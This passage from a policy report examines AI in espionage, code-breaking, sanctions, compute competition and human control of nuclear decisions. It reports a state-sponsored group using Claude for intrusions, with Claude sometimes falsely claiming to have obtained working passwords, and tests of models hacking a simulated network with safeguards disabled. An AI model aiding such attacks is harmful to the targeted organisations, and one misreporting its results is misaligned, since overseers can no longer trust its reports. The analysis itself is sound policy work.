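Tasking fails if collectors don't recognise what officials want. In human intelligence, the collectors are case officers, who recruit and run foreign agents. Mulligan (2026), a RAND researcher and former CIA case officer, doubts in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, also in the CIA's journal, that most case officers would notice if a contact mentioned extreme ultraviolet lithography, a process for making the most advanced chips. He wants all of them to have basic training in AI. For satellites, tasking means choosing where to point the camera. Software that detects unusual activity at a base can schedule another picture before an analyst has seen the first.

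AI changes collection less evenly. It can help hackers reach messages on a rival's computers. It does little for satellites, but commercial companies already sell images with a resolution of about 30 cm to anyone. Mulligan suggests that case officers use a model to choose meeting places, and to plan how to approach a potential agent using social media and past reports. SCSP's *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), from an American think tank on technology and security, also favours AI-assisted recruitment, but would leave the final decision to an accountable person.

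AI has made the most difference in processing. According to an essay in The Cipher Brief, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, has software that identifies speakers and translates more than 90 languages. Computer vision does much of the work of examining drone video, which analysts once had to watch for hours. The CIA's OSIRIS system summarises large amounts of text from open sources, such as news and social media, and answers analysts' questions through a chatbot. AI saves little time on reports from human agents because they are usually short.

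AI can help an agency find much more of the intelligence that matters, even if no single report arrives sooner. Suppose an agency intercepts a million phone calls a day, of which 1,000 matter, and its linguists can listen to 11,000. If they chose calls at random, they would hear about 11 that mattered. If AI software flags 90% of the important calls and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, the linguists get 10,890 calls, including 900 important ones. Real agencies already select calls by phone number and keyword, so their gain would be smaller, but they would not have to hire more linguists to get it.

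Analysis is harder to automate. Just Security's *Harnessing the Transformative Potential of AI in Intelligence Analysis* finds that language models can already do tasks such as summarising reports and combining written sources, but that others remain "largely aspirational", such as predicting political upheavals accurately and correlating every type of intelligence without human help. Models have improved quickly, but analytical judgements are still hard to check. An agency can check a translation against the original recording within minutes, but it may wait years to learn, if it ever does, whether a judgement about a foreign leader's intentions was right.

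AI could also change how intelligence reaches officials, which in Washington still depends heavily on daily briefings. In a hypothetical example from the essay in The Cipher Brief, an ambassador questions an AI system in the half hour before meeting a foreign official and tests an assumption against several scenarios. With such a system, officials could ask follow-up questions at any time, but often no analyst would be there to tell them that the evidence was weak.

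### What agencies have adopted

The most detailed public account of AI at the CIA comes from its deputy director, Michael Ellis. He said in an April 2026 speech that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* mentions data processing and translation among them. The CIA had also used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, and Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that no person took part in writing it.

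Ellis expects "AI co-workers" in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years. They would draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's standards, but he says they "won't do the thinking for our analysts". He expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

These announcements are much better evidence of what the CIA wants to do than of what it has gained. Many of the three hundred projects could be small trials. Ellis's reported remarks don't indicate whether the first report was more like a machine-written summary of foreign news, which would be a modest achievement, or a sound assessment of Xi Jinping's plans for Taiwan, which would be remarkable.

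Much less is public about China. In March 2026, America's annual threat assessment called China the "most capable competitor" in AI, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). It cited China's large-scale adoption of AI, large pool of talent, extensive data and government funding. These points concern the country as a whole and reveal little about its spies. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, also told senators about an AI-assisted extortion campaign that she said was run from China. Extortion is more typical of criminals than of intelligence services, so the case is weak evidence of what Chinese agencies do.

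In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work. The group broke into a small number of its targets, and Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. If Anthropic's attribution to China is correct, China benefited from a leading American model without having to build one, which would make an American lead in AI less valuable for espionage.

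### Why faster processing is not enough

Amdahl's law, which limits how much AI could speed up a weapons programme, applies to intelligence too. If a step takes a fraction f of the whole cycle and becomes s times faster, the whole cycle becomes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If processing takes 40% of the cycle time and becomes ten times faster, S is 1 / (0.6 + 0.04), or about 1.6. Even if processing took no time, the cycle would be only about 1.7 times as fast. The table shows this for a hypothetical 100-hour cycle.

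| Step | Hours now | Processing ten times faster | Analysis and delivery also twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasking | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Collection | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Processing | 40 | 4 | 4 |
| Analysis | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Delivery | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 100 | 64 | 51.5 |
| Speed-up | – | 1.6 times | 1.9 times |

Much of the remaining time goes to steps that AI doesn't remove. A satellite has to pass over its target again, and an agent has to find a safe moment to make contact. According to the essay in The Cipher Brief, an analyst may get a machine-generated correlation in seconds, then wait hours or days for other agencies to comment, someone to check the sources, and a manager to approve the result. Faster collection can lengthen these delays because it gives the same reviewers more material to check.

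America's 2026 air campaign against Iran seems to have met a similar limit. According to the same essay, AI combined targeting data in real time to support strikes on about 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Steckler put the Pentagon's Maven system at 5,000 targets a day once it included Claude, so finding targets probably wasn't what held the campaign back. Aircraft, munitions and approvals are more likely limits. The number of targets also doesn't show how many of them AI identified correctly.

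Grunspan and colleagues propose replacing the intelligence cycle with a network of small teams of people and AI systems. Collection, analysis and delivery would happen at the same time, and teams could act within their mission without asking superiors for permission. This would reduce the delay between steps, which is the main bottleneck. But some of that delay comes from having a second person check for mistakes, and without that check a misreading could go straight to a president. Grunspan and colleagues accept that their plan depends on substantial advances in AI.

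### Spying through computer networks

An intelligence service that breaks into a rival's computers can read documents the rival never transmitted, and AI is making such break-ins cheaper. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that these two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. OpenAI had already rated Astra at its "critical" level for cybersecurity and planned to restrict the model's most powerful cyber abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

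At $168 each, a thousand hacking attempts would cost $168,000, a trivial sum for a great power and one that even a poor country could afford. An agency that now reserves its best hackers for a few dozen important targets could try to hack thousands of ministries, suppliers and laboratories.

But the institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Those conditions matter more for espionage than for sabotage, because a spy may need to stay in a network unnoticed for months, while a saboteur may need only a few minutes of access. A test on an undefended network can't show whether a model could stay hidden that long. AI also helps defenders find the same flaws first, so states that repair their systems slowly will probably lose the most.

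### Reading stored messages

Intelligence agencies record encrypted messages that they can't yet read. To communicate privately, two computers usually start by agreeing on a secret key, and they protect this exchange with a mathematical problem that is easy to set and extremely hard to solve. An agency that has recorded both the exchange and the messages can read them years later if it has a new method for solving the problem. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that, according to the NSA, adversaries are already storing encrypted information for this purpose.

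AI may provide a new way to break encryption before quantum computers, the source most experts expected. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks, neither of which affected any system in use. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly reported more serious findings. Working separately and testing unreleased models, each company had discovered flaws in some of the encryption methods that internet traffic relies on. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so they have existed as long as the methods have. Both companies promptly told the US government. They haven't named the algorithms and aren't publishing their own methods.

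The companies also say there is no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, which rely on different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. The NSA and two other US agencies had already said on 2 December that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported the next day that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

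The joint statement two days later confirmed that the weaknesses are real, but not that anyone can use them to read a message. A method that cut the time needed to break a key from a trillion years to a billion would interest mathematicians but still be of no use to an intelligence agency. Green (2026), in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, a comment on the July attacks, explains why outsiders find some results easier to check than others. If an attack recovers keys within hours, anyone can run the code to check that it works. A subtler improvement may need a formal proof, and experts to confirm that the proof addresses the right question. Outsiders can't check the December findings in either way because no method has been published.

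Revealing that an encryption method can be broken makes the attack less valuable, even if the attack stays secret, because it encourages everyone to change their encryption. Suppose state A has recorded state B's messages for years and finds a practical attack at the start of 2031. If B is still using the old encryption, A can read that morning's messages. If B switched at the start of 2027, the newest message A can read is four years old. If intelligence loses half its value every two years, that message is worth a quarter of a fresh one, and older ones are worth less. But switching doesn't protect the messages A has already recorded, and some secrets, such as a warhead design or an agent's identity, stay valuable for decades.

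The benefit to A therefore depends mainly on how slowly B switches. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027. A US executive order of June 2026 gave federal agencies until 2030 or 2031 to protect their most important systems and until 2035 to complete the change. NIST (2026) now urges organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans. Some equipment will need new hardware, so poorer governments and old military systems may stay exposed the longest.

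A would benefit if B never learned that a weakness existed. Christopher Soghoian, a specialist in privacy and security, asks whether the NSA already knew about these weaknesses (Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*), and nobody without access to classified information can answer. Since then, Reuters has reported that the NSA was considering security clearances for AI code-breaking research and steps to limit what commercial users of AI could discover, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, adds that the agency might get a "first look" at new findings, and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused their work. The NSA disputes reports that it asked for a pause and says it isn't slowing AI (Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

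A first look could give American spies a period in which only they could use a weakness, but it would probably be short. Two companies found weaknesses separately in recent months, so a third could too, and the best Chinese models are only months behind. Soghoian thinks that telling American laboratories to stop would be unwise and wouldn't work. He seems right at least that it wouldn't work, since an American order doesn't bind a laboratory in Beijing.

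The new standards might also have weaknesses. On 30 November, Anthropic published separate research on lattices, the type of mathematics behind the post-quantum standards. It said the results had no practical consequences today but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". Outside cryptographers saw no threat to systems in use, and NIST remains confident in its standards. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that AI has become good at code-breaking at an ideal time, because the world is already replacing its old algorithms and can test the new ones hard before relying on them. If the new standards hold, AI may make intercepted messages harder to read than before, and agencies will depend more on hacking and human sources.

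### Deception, fabrication and overload

AI can also produce false information for a rival's AI to sort. Mulligan imagines a state that makes ten fake phone calls a day for every genuine one of intelligence value, using voices that nobody can tell from real ones. In the earlier example, that adds 10,000 fakes to the million calls. If the software flags 90% of the fakes, the linguists have nearly 20,000 calls to hear and time for only 11,000. They would hear about 500 genuine important calls instead of 900, mixed with about 5,000 fakes, so only one in eleven of the calls that sounded important would be real. Analysts who couldn't tell the real calls from the fakes might be better off with no intercepts.

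This operation would be hard to keep up, because the fake calls would have to come from the right phones, fit the movements of the people supposedly speaking and agree with one another for months. But the deceiver doesn't need every fake to succeed, because once analysts know that some calls are fake, they have reason to doubt the real ones.

Human agents can fabricate intelligence too. An agent who has lost access to secrets but wants to keep being paid could give a model some real names, an organisation chart and his past reports, and have it write plausible new ones. Mulligan warns that any fabricator can now produce convincing photographs and documents, which once required an intelligence agency's help. Even without AI, an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball invented mobile biological weapons laboratories, and his claims became part of the American case for invading Iraq in 2003.

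Automation bias is a danger even when the information is accurate. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, a research note in the CIA's journal, Pfaff (2026) warns that models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses, and that analysts may give these too much weight because they sound authoritative. Pfaff also worries that models steer everyone towards the most common interpretation. If five analysts reach the same conclusion after consulting the same model, a president may see a consensus, although their agreement is worth little more than one opinion.

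Junior analysts may suffer most, because they learn judgement partly by arguing over drafts with experienced colleagues, and Pfaff thinks AI could reduce those exchanges. Just Security reports that buyouts and early retirements have already reduced the number of experienced American analysts, and treats this as a reason to adopt AI faster. The departures are also a reason for caution, because the analysts leaving are the best able to notice when a model is wrong.

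Pfaff proposes that analysts mark which parts of a report came from AI and describe the prompts they used. She also proposes that agencies consult several models, protect dissent and investigate cases where AI contributed to a mistaken judgement. These measures are sensible and fairly cheap, but each adds time to the part of the cycle that is already slow.

### The future of human sources

Mulligan argues that human agents will matter more as AI improves, for three largely independent reasons. AI will make good technical collection cheap, so technical collection will give a state less advantage over rivals who also have it. Human sources can help agencies separate real information from large numbers of fakes. And if people can't trust electronic messages, old methods will become more useful, such as the dead drop, in which an agent leaves material at a hidden spot for someone else to collect.

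He explains the first reason with horse racing. In the 1980s, gamblers with computers and statistics made fortunes by beating people who judged horses by eye. Now every serious gambler uses statistics and the odds already reflect them, so an edge increasingly comes from noticing what the data leave out. Intelligence competition between the United States and China may develop similarly, but only if their technical abilities are close. While one state is far ahead in satellites, hacking or computing capacity, it can still gain an edge from statistical analysis.

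The second reason is stronger. In the example of the fake calls, an agent inside the ministry might know that a call took place but not what the callers said. The intercept supplies the words, and the agent confirms that they are real. Agents can also report on intentions that nobody has written down and that no photograph could show. In the early 1980s, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, revealed that Soviet leaders genuinely feared a surprise attack by NATO.

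But AI also makes agents harder to recruit and keep alive. Cameras record a case officer's movements, and software can search the recordings for patterns years later if the security service keeps the data. If the officer passes a stranger in the street, the service can use facial recognition to identify the stranger and start watching them too. No security service can check every discarded paper cup for a hidden memory card, but it can check every cup dropped by someone it already suspects. Mulligan concludes that American officers will need better cover, and that more of them will have to work without official posts.

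AI may also help agencies check whether their agents are honest. Mulligan cites a system that told liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory, though he expects it to do worse in the field. If five of an agency's 100 agents were lying and the system were 98% accurate for both liars and honest agents, it would catch nearly all five liars and wrongly flag about two honest agents. Dropping an honest agent who works in a rival's defence ministry could do more harm than all the lies the system prevented.

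Mulligan is persuasive about the value of each agent, but human intelligence as a whole won't necessarily deliver more. He acknowledges that the number of sources could fall while the value of each remaining one rises. Surveillance also helps the state where the spying takes place. China and Russia watch their own cities closely, so AI could cause the United States to lose more sources in Beijing and Moscow than they lose in Washington. The law determines how closely American agencies may watch cities at home.

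### Whether better intelligence calms rivals

Better intelligence can reassure the side that has it and frighten its rival. In the late 1950s, many Americans feared that the Soviet Union was building hundreds of intercontinental missiles. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped persuade US intelligence that it had no more than about 25 launchers for them. This was a great relief in Washington. The next month a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, announced in a speech how far ahead the United States was. Soviet leaders now realized that the Americans knew about their weakness, and some historians count this among the reasons Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba a year later.

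AI could make spying more alarming to its targets, partly through hacking, because the access that lets a spy read a network often lets an attacker disable it. If a country finds American software planted in one of its military networks, its officers can't easily tell whether the software is there to watch them or to cut their communications. If AI makes break-ins easier, officers will find more of them.

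The other comes from what some intelligence officers hope to do with AI. In the last phase of the plan by Grunspan and colleagues, AI would on its own find and exploit opportunities to influence adversaries, to "persistently shape adversary behavior while avoiding direct confrontation". The plan is a proposal, and the journal carries a disclaimer that it is not CIA policy, but Chinese and Russian officials can still read it. A government that believed a rival's AI was already manipulating its choices might distrust even a sincere message in a crisis.

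Intelligence about what a rival intends is more likely to calm a crisis than intelligence about where its weapons are. A state that learns its rival is afraid and has no plans to attack can relax, and the rival is no worse off. But if the state learns where the rival keeps its mobile launchers, the rival has something new to fear. So far, AI has helped most with images, recordings and other plentiful data, which reveal more about where things are than about what leaders want. Intercepted conversations can reveal intentions, but the leaders whose intentions matter most are usually careful about what they say on the phone.

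## Whether financial reserves can be turned into AI-based power

Money is far less scarce for great powers than well-placed spies, and AI could make it more useful in three ways. AI could help a state earn higher returns on its reserves. It could also make sanctions and other financial pressure on rivals more effective. Finally, a rich state could pay for the computing capacity, skilled workers and electricity that advanced AI depends on.

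### What reserves are for

A government may suddenly need its reserves to pay for imports or steady its currency. China's reserves fell by nearly $1 trillion between mid-2014 and early 2017, partly because it was selling dollars to support the yuan. *Trends in reserve management* (2026), a survey by the trade publication Central Banking, found that half of 94 central banks had intervened in currency markets in the previous 12 months.

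Reserve managers therefore keep most of the money in assets they can sell within days at a predictable price, such as US government bonds. *Central banks are riding the wave of persistent volatility* (2026) reports that preserving capital was still the leading investment objective in a survey of 90 central banks and other public investors by OMFIF, a London think tank. Software that found an excellent ten-year investment would be of little use to a manager who might need the cash next week.

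Central banks have been slow to use AI for this work. OMFIF's *Central banks are confronting the AI dilemma* reports that 61% of those surveyed in 2025 said AI was not yet meaningfully supporting their operations. Those that used it mostly did so to scan market news, flag anomalies and summarise reports. In 2026, OMFIF said central banks were considering how best to integrate AI into their work. Central Banking's *Managers predict moderate AI impact on reserves* reports that respondents, on average, rated the change they expected AI to make to reserve management over the next year at three out of five.

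According to OMFIF, the central banks that use AI most are also the most worried about it. AI tools often misread unusual situations, which are the situations reserves are held for. One bank already testing AI feared that wider use of AI in trading could make buyers disappear within minutes in a crisis that would once have unfolded over days.

### What an extra percentage point would buy

China has the world's largest reserves, so it has the most to gain from managing them better. Its reserves were $3.4052 trillion at the end of October, according to the official figure reported by the state news agency Xinhua (Liu 2026, *10月末我国外汇储备规模为34052亿美元*). One extra percentage point of return would bring in about $34 billion a year.

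That is almost the price of the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), an entry in a research group's database, estimates that SpaceX's site in Tennessee has cost $35.8 billion so far. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the cost of one of China's largest, in Inner Mongolia, at $6.4 billion.

| Extra return on China's reserves | Extra income a year | Compared with the cost of Colossus 2 | Compared with the cost of Horinger |
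|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 points | $1.7 billion | 5% | 27% |
| 0.25 points | $8.5 billion | 24% | 133% |
| 1 point | $34 billion | 95% | 532% |

A full percentage point of extra return is a lot to expect from managing safe bonds better. In Central Banking's survey of reserve trends, 83 of 100 respondents already used active strategies meant to beat a benchmark, so they have probably already made the easy gains. If every large investor used similar AI, none would have much of an edge over the others.

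Taking more risk is a more reliable way to raise returns. If shares return five percentage points a year more than bonds on average, China would have to move a fifth of its reserves, about $680 billion, from bonds into shares to earn one extra point overall. If share prices then fell by 30%, it would lose about $200 billion, quite possibly during the same crisis that made it need the money. Even without shares, ordinary market movements can be larger than the gain. Xinhua's *China's forex reserves fall 1.11 pct in September* (2026) reports that changes in exchange rates and asset prices cut the reserves by $38.1 billion that month.

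Extra dollars would also help China's AI industry less than the table suggests. Builders and electricity in Inner Mongolia are paid for in yuan, which the government can raise by taxing or borrowing at home. China needs dollars only for imports, and the United States restricts the ones Chinese AI companies want most, advanced chips and the machines that make them.

The question hardly arises for the United States, because it can pay for most things abroad in its own currency and holds relatively little foreign currency. Russia built up large reserves, but Western governments froze about $300 billion of them in 2022, and better investment software would not have prevented that.

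### Finding evaders

Freezing Russia's reserves was fairly simple because everyone knew whose money it was. Most sanctions are harder to enforce, since someone has to find out who really owns a company or where a shipment ends up.

American sanctions on a person also cover any company in which sanctioned parties together own a stake of at least 50%, directly or indirectly. Suppose a sanctioned official owns 30% of a shipping firm and 60% of a holding company, which owns another 25% of the shipping firm. The holding company is then under sanctions too, so its whole 25% counts. Sanctioned parties own 55% of the shipping firm in total, so American companies can't deal with it. This is easy to work out for one firm, and AI could do it for hundreds of thousands, using company registers in dozens of languages with names spelled in several ways. It would still miss the official's share if a cousin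 held it for him and no document mentioned the arrangement.

Governments have used AI for work related to sanctions enforcement for decades. In the 1990s, the US Treasury's financial crime unit had software that linked reports of large cash transactions to help investigators find money launderers. It is harder to say what today's much better AI adds to enforcement. A convincing answer would need figures on how many evasion networks the software found that investigators had missed, and how much sooner it found them.

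The case for expecting a large gain from AI is that sanctions work badly now. CSIS's *Economic Warfare and Military Power* calls them "the area bombing of economic statecraft", because governments struggle to tell military supplies from ordinary trade. Enforcement is also slow. After 2022, sanctioned chips reached Russia through intermediaries in Central Asia, and refineries in India and Turkey relabelled Russian oil. Each transaction was small, and the goods moved faster than auditors could follow. CSIS proposes that governments track supply chains down to individual transactions. AI would be an obvious tool for analysing that much data, but the proposal is not evidence that AI would work.

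The benefit depends on how quickly the evader can adapt. If investigators take D months to find and block a front company, and the evader takes R months to replace it, the evader can trade for a fraction D/(D + R) of the time.

| Months to find a front company | Months to replace it | Share of the time the evader can trade |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 92% |
| 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 89% |

The second row shows how AI might help investigators. The third shows what happens if AI also helps the evader register companies and forge paperwork. An evader that sets up several front companies in advance might never have to stop trading.

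### Choosing sanctions that hurt

AI could also help officials predict which sanctions would do the most damage. CSIS suggests targeting inputs that a rival can't easily replace. China already has this kind of leverage over the United States because it mines 60–70% and processes more than 85% of the world's rare earths, which are metals used in magnets and electronics. With a good model of supply chains, officials might find similar weak points in China's economy and foresee harm to their own side, as when American chip controls disrupted allied carmakers.

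Such a model would have few past cases to learn from. *Hit It with Your Best Shot*, a CNAS study (Kilcrease 2026), compares 20 American campaigns of economic pressure on 11 criteria. This is a sensible way to draw lessons from history, but a statistical model with 11 factors and only 20 cases can easily fit patterns that are due to chance.

Kilcrease's conclusions also suggest that better analysis has limited value. She finds that economic pressure depends mainly on the overall balance of leverage between two countries and much less on individual chokepoints. Targets always adapt, and third countries, allied or adversarial, can undermine the effort. CSIS blames the failures on a lack of analytical precision. Kilcrease's argument is more persuasive for a target as large as China, which can retaliate however precise the sanctions are. CSIS's argument is stronger where the United States already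 controls something its rival needs and the main problem is smuggling, as with advanced chips.

More effective sanctions could also drive countries away from the dollar. In OMFIF's 2026 survey, more central banks planned to reduce their dollar holdings over the next ten years than to increase them, the first such result since OMFIF began asking in 2023. By September, China's central bank had bought gold for 23 months in a row. If AI helped Washington find and block more dollar payments, other governments would have another reason to hold gold instead, because Washington can't freeze gold they store at home.

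### Buying computing capacity

The most direct way to turn wealth into AI-based power is to buy computing capacity. Outsiders can use satellite images to estimate how much China has bought at Huawei's data center in Horinger. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, identifies the cooling equipment on each building and works out how much heat it can remove, which indicates how much power the computers can use. It then uses estimates of Huawei's chip sales to judge which chips are inside.

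They estimate that Horinger has the computing capacity of about 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip used as a common unit, or around 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. Their 90% confidence interval is 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or 3% to 13% of Colossus 2. In a broad search, they found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

Epoch AI's cost and power estimates show how much more China pays for each unit of computing.

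| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity in H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
| Capital cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion |
| Cost per H100-equivalent | $79,000 | $32,000 |
| Power for computers | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| Power per H100-equivalent | 2.1 kW | 0.9 kW |

At Horinger's prices, a Chinese copy of Colossus 2 would cost about $88 billion. That is less than 3% of the value of China's reserves, and a determined enough government could raise the money. The copy would need about 2.3 gigawatts of power. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that China already has more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, so this looks manageable too.

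The obstacle is the supply of chips. The copy would take almost 1.5 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, and Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei had sold only 907,000 to all its customers by the end of March 2026. Offering Huawei more money wouldn't quickly produce enough chips. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that the company has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it can't meet demand at home.

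Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei produces about 4% as much total computing capacity as Nvidia. A major reason is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies it with data. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028, and to get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would have as much as Nvidia, but its computing output would still be about 11% of Nvidia's.

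American export policy could change this much faster than Chinese spending could. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more AI computing capacity than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, the chips would cost $90 billion. China's reserves would be well suited to this purchase because the seller wants dollars, but the sale would need Washington's permission.

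The Council also says that a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would still leave it below half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with Somala and Bye's estimate, which implies that the same increase would take Huawei to four times Nvidia's present output. Even the smaller gap they estimate is far too large for China to close with money in the next year or two.

### Renting, building quickly and hiring

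A company that can't import American chips may be able to rent them in another country. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm, provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China itself. In mid-November 2026, the US government issued a rule restricting such remote access. Overseas data centres that serve companies in countries including China and Russia must now identify their end users (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology*). Chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries will also face extra licensing requirements.

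The rule is only weeks old, so nobody knows yet how well it works. Its success will depend partly on whether data centre operators can identify who is behind front companies, a problem sanctions investigators also face.

A government also has to spend its money quickly. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, it grows almost elevenfold in two years, which is about how long a building at Horinger has taken to go from the start of shell construction to full operation. A state that took two years to build a site as large as today's largest would finish with less than a tenth of the capacity of the largest site at that time. SpaceX took under 16 months to go from clearing land at Colossus 2 to the site's present capacity. It installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because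 approval was quicker there.

China's clearest advantage is electricity. Yew and Wen (2026) argue in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* that building so many power stations could help China narrow the gap. Cheap, plentiful power makes it easier to run chips that use two and a half times as much electricity for the same work. It doesn't produce more chips, but it would become much more valuable if China solved its memory shortage while American companies were still waiting for grid connections.

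Recruiting skilled people is harder than buying electricity, because they can decide where to live. Segal writes that China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, but that the United States attracts the most talented. Higher salaries might keep more of them in China. But researchers who want to train the largest models also need the largest data centres, so the chip shortage probably makes recruitment harder too.

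### Whose power the money buys

Private companies, including SpaceX, Google, Microsoft and Meta, own the sites that have held the record for computing capacity. The US government can stop these companies from exporting chips and can pay to use their models, but it doesn't own what they build. If they stopped investing because AI was not profitable enough, the government would have to spend far more to maintain America's lead. China's government has less computing capacity available to it, but Segal thinks it has firmer control over the companies that own that capacity.

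In RAND's *AI and Geopolitics* (2023), Pavel, Ke and colleagues considered scenarios in which American companies, the US government, China or an international consortium controlled AI. The experts they consulted thought China was highly unlikely to produce a major new advance. Those experts probably underestimated China, whose best open models are now only months behind the frontier. The researchers also argued that AI had no obvious inputs for governments to control, but the memory shortage has since made that hard to believe.

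RAND's later study, *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is possible and will transform the world. Pavel, Ke and colleagues described eight scenarios after 26 interviews, mostly with AI experts. In four scenarios, AGI development is decentralised, with several countries or companies in a close race. In the other four, it is centralised, with one country or company far ahead.

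| Outcome | Decentralised development | Centralised development |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains | A coalition of democracies leads | American dominance, as in the 1990s |
| US adversaries gain | A new cold war, with the two sides roughly equal | Chinese dominance |
| Both lose power | A "wild frontier" | An "AGI coup" |
| AGI development stops | Several developers halt | War |

Pavel and colleagues chose these scenarios because they would matter most, and don't claim they are the most likely. The study is most useful for its account of what affects how widely AI development spreads. High costs and export controls limit it to a few developers, while cheaper methods spread it. Copying also spreads it, since a finished model is only software.

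The table has no separate row for the United States and China both gaining at the expense of everyone else, the outcome that bears most directly on whether AI favours existing powers. Pavel and colleagues mention this possibility but include it in the first two rows because one side would usually gain more. Present evidence fits it rather well. The two countries together had about 90% of the world's AI cluster capacity in May 2025. China is far behind the United States in computing capacity but far ahead of Russia, which has a larger nuclear arsenal than China and faces the same restrictions on American chips.

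The gains may not stay so concentrated, mainly because any government can download a recent Chinese model for free. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* also reports that Chinese-made chips have begun to run popular models. A poor country could therefore get AI almost as good as the best without building a supercomputer like Colossus.

However, it could not run as many copies. If each AI agent needs one H100-equivalent, a country with 500 could run 500 agents at once, while Horinger could run 81,000 and Colossus 2 more than a million. Five hundred agents might be plenty for breaking into a rival's foreign ministry or planning a small military operation, but they would be far too few to search all of a rival's intercepted phone calls or carry out thousands of weapons research projects at once. Downloadable models therefore reduce the great powers' advantage more in tasks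 that need one good answer than in tasks that need an enormous amount of work.

Cheaper training would not necessarily remove that advantage either. If a new method cut the cost of training a frontier model a hundredfold, dozens more governments could afford to train one, and RAND expects development to spread in this way. But the owners of the largest data centres could use the same method to train a much bigger model or run many more experiments. The newcomers would catch up only if the extra computing gave the leaders little benefit.

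## Checks within states on military and intelligence uses of AI

Governments must decide what their armed forces and intelligence services may do with advanced AI. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. They have not agreed on how much of the work leading up to a launch decision machines may do.

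### Three meanings of human control

Suppose a nuclear weapon has destroyed an American base overseas, and the military has 40 prepared responses, from waiting for better information to a large nuclear strike. AI software scores all 40 and shows the president the top three, all nuclear strikes. The president has six minutes to decide. He or she chooses one and reads out the codes that prove the order is genuine.

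The president in this example is "in the loop". Under a definition the Pentagon adopted in 2012, this means the system can't attack a target until a person has selected and authorised it. If the software had begun its preferred strike and left the president only the power to stop it, the president would have been "on the loop".

"Meaningful human control" is a more demanding standard with no agreed definition. Su and colleagues find that debates about it stress accountability, judgement and the ability to intervene, though governments interpret these very differently. On a strict reading, the president would need to know that the software had removed 37 options, find out why, and have time to restore the option of waiting.

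If software shortlists responses for a president and includes the best one 90% of the time, even a very wise president can't choose it from the shortlist more often than that. The shortlist might still help. A president with six minutes to decide might find the best of 40 responses half the time, but recognise it 80% of the time when it is on a list of three. With the software, that president would choose the best response 72% of the time (0.9 × 0.8). Staff officers also narrow lists, but a president can ask them what they left out.

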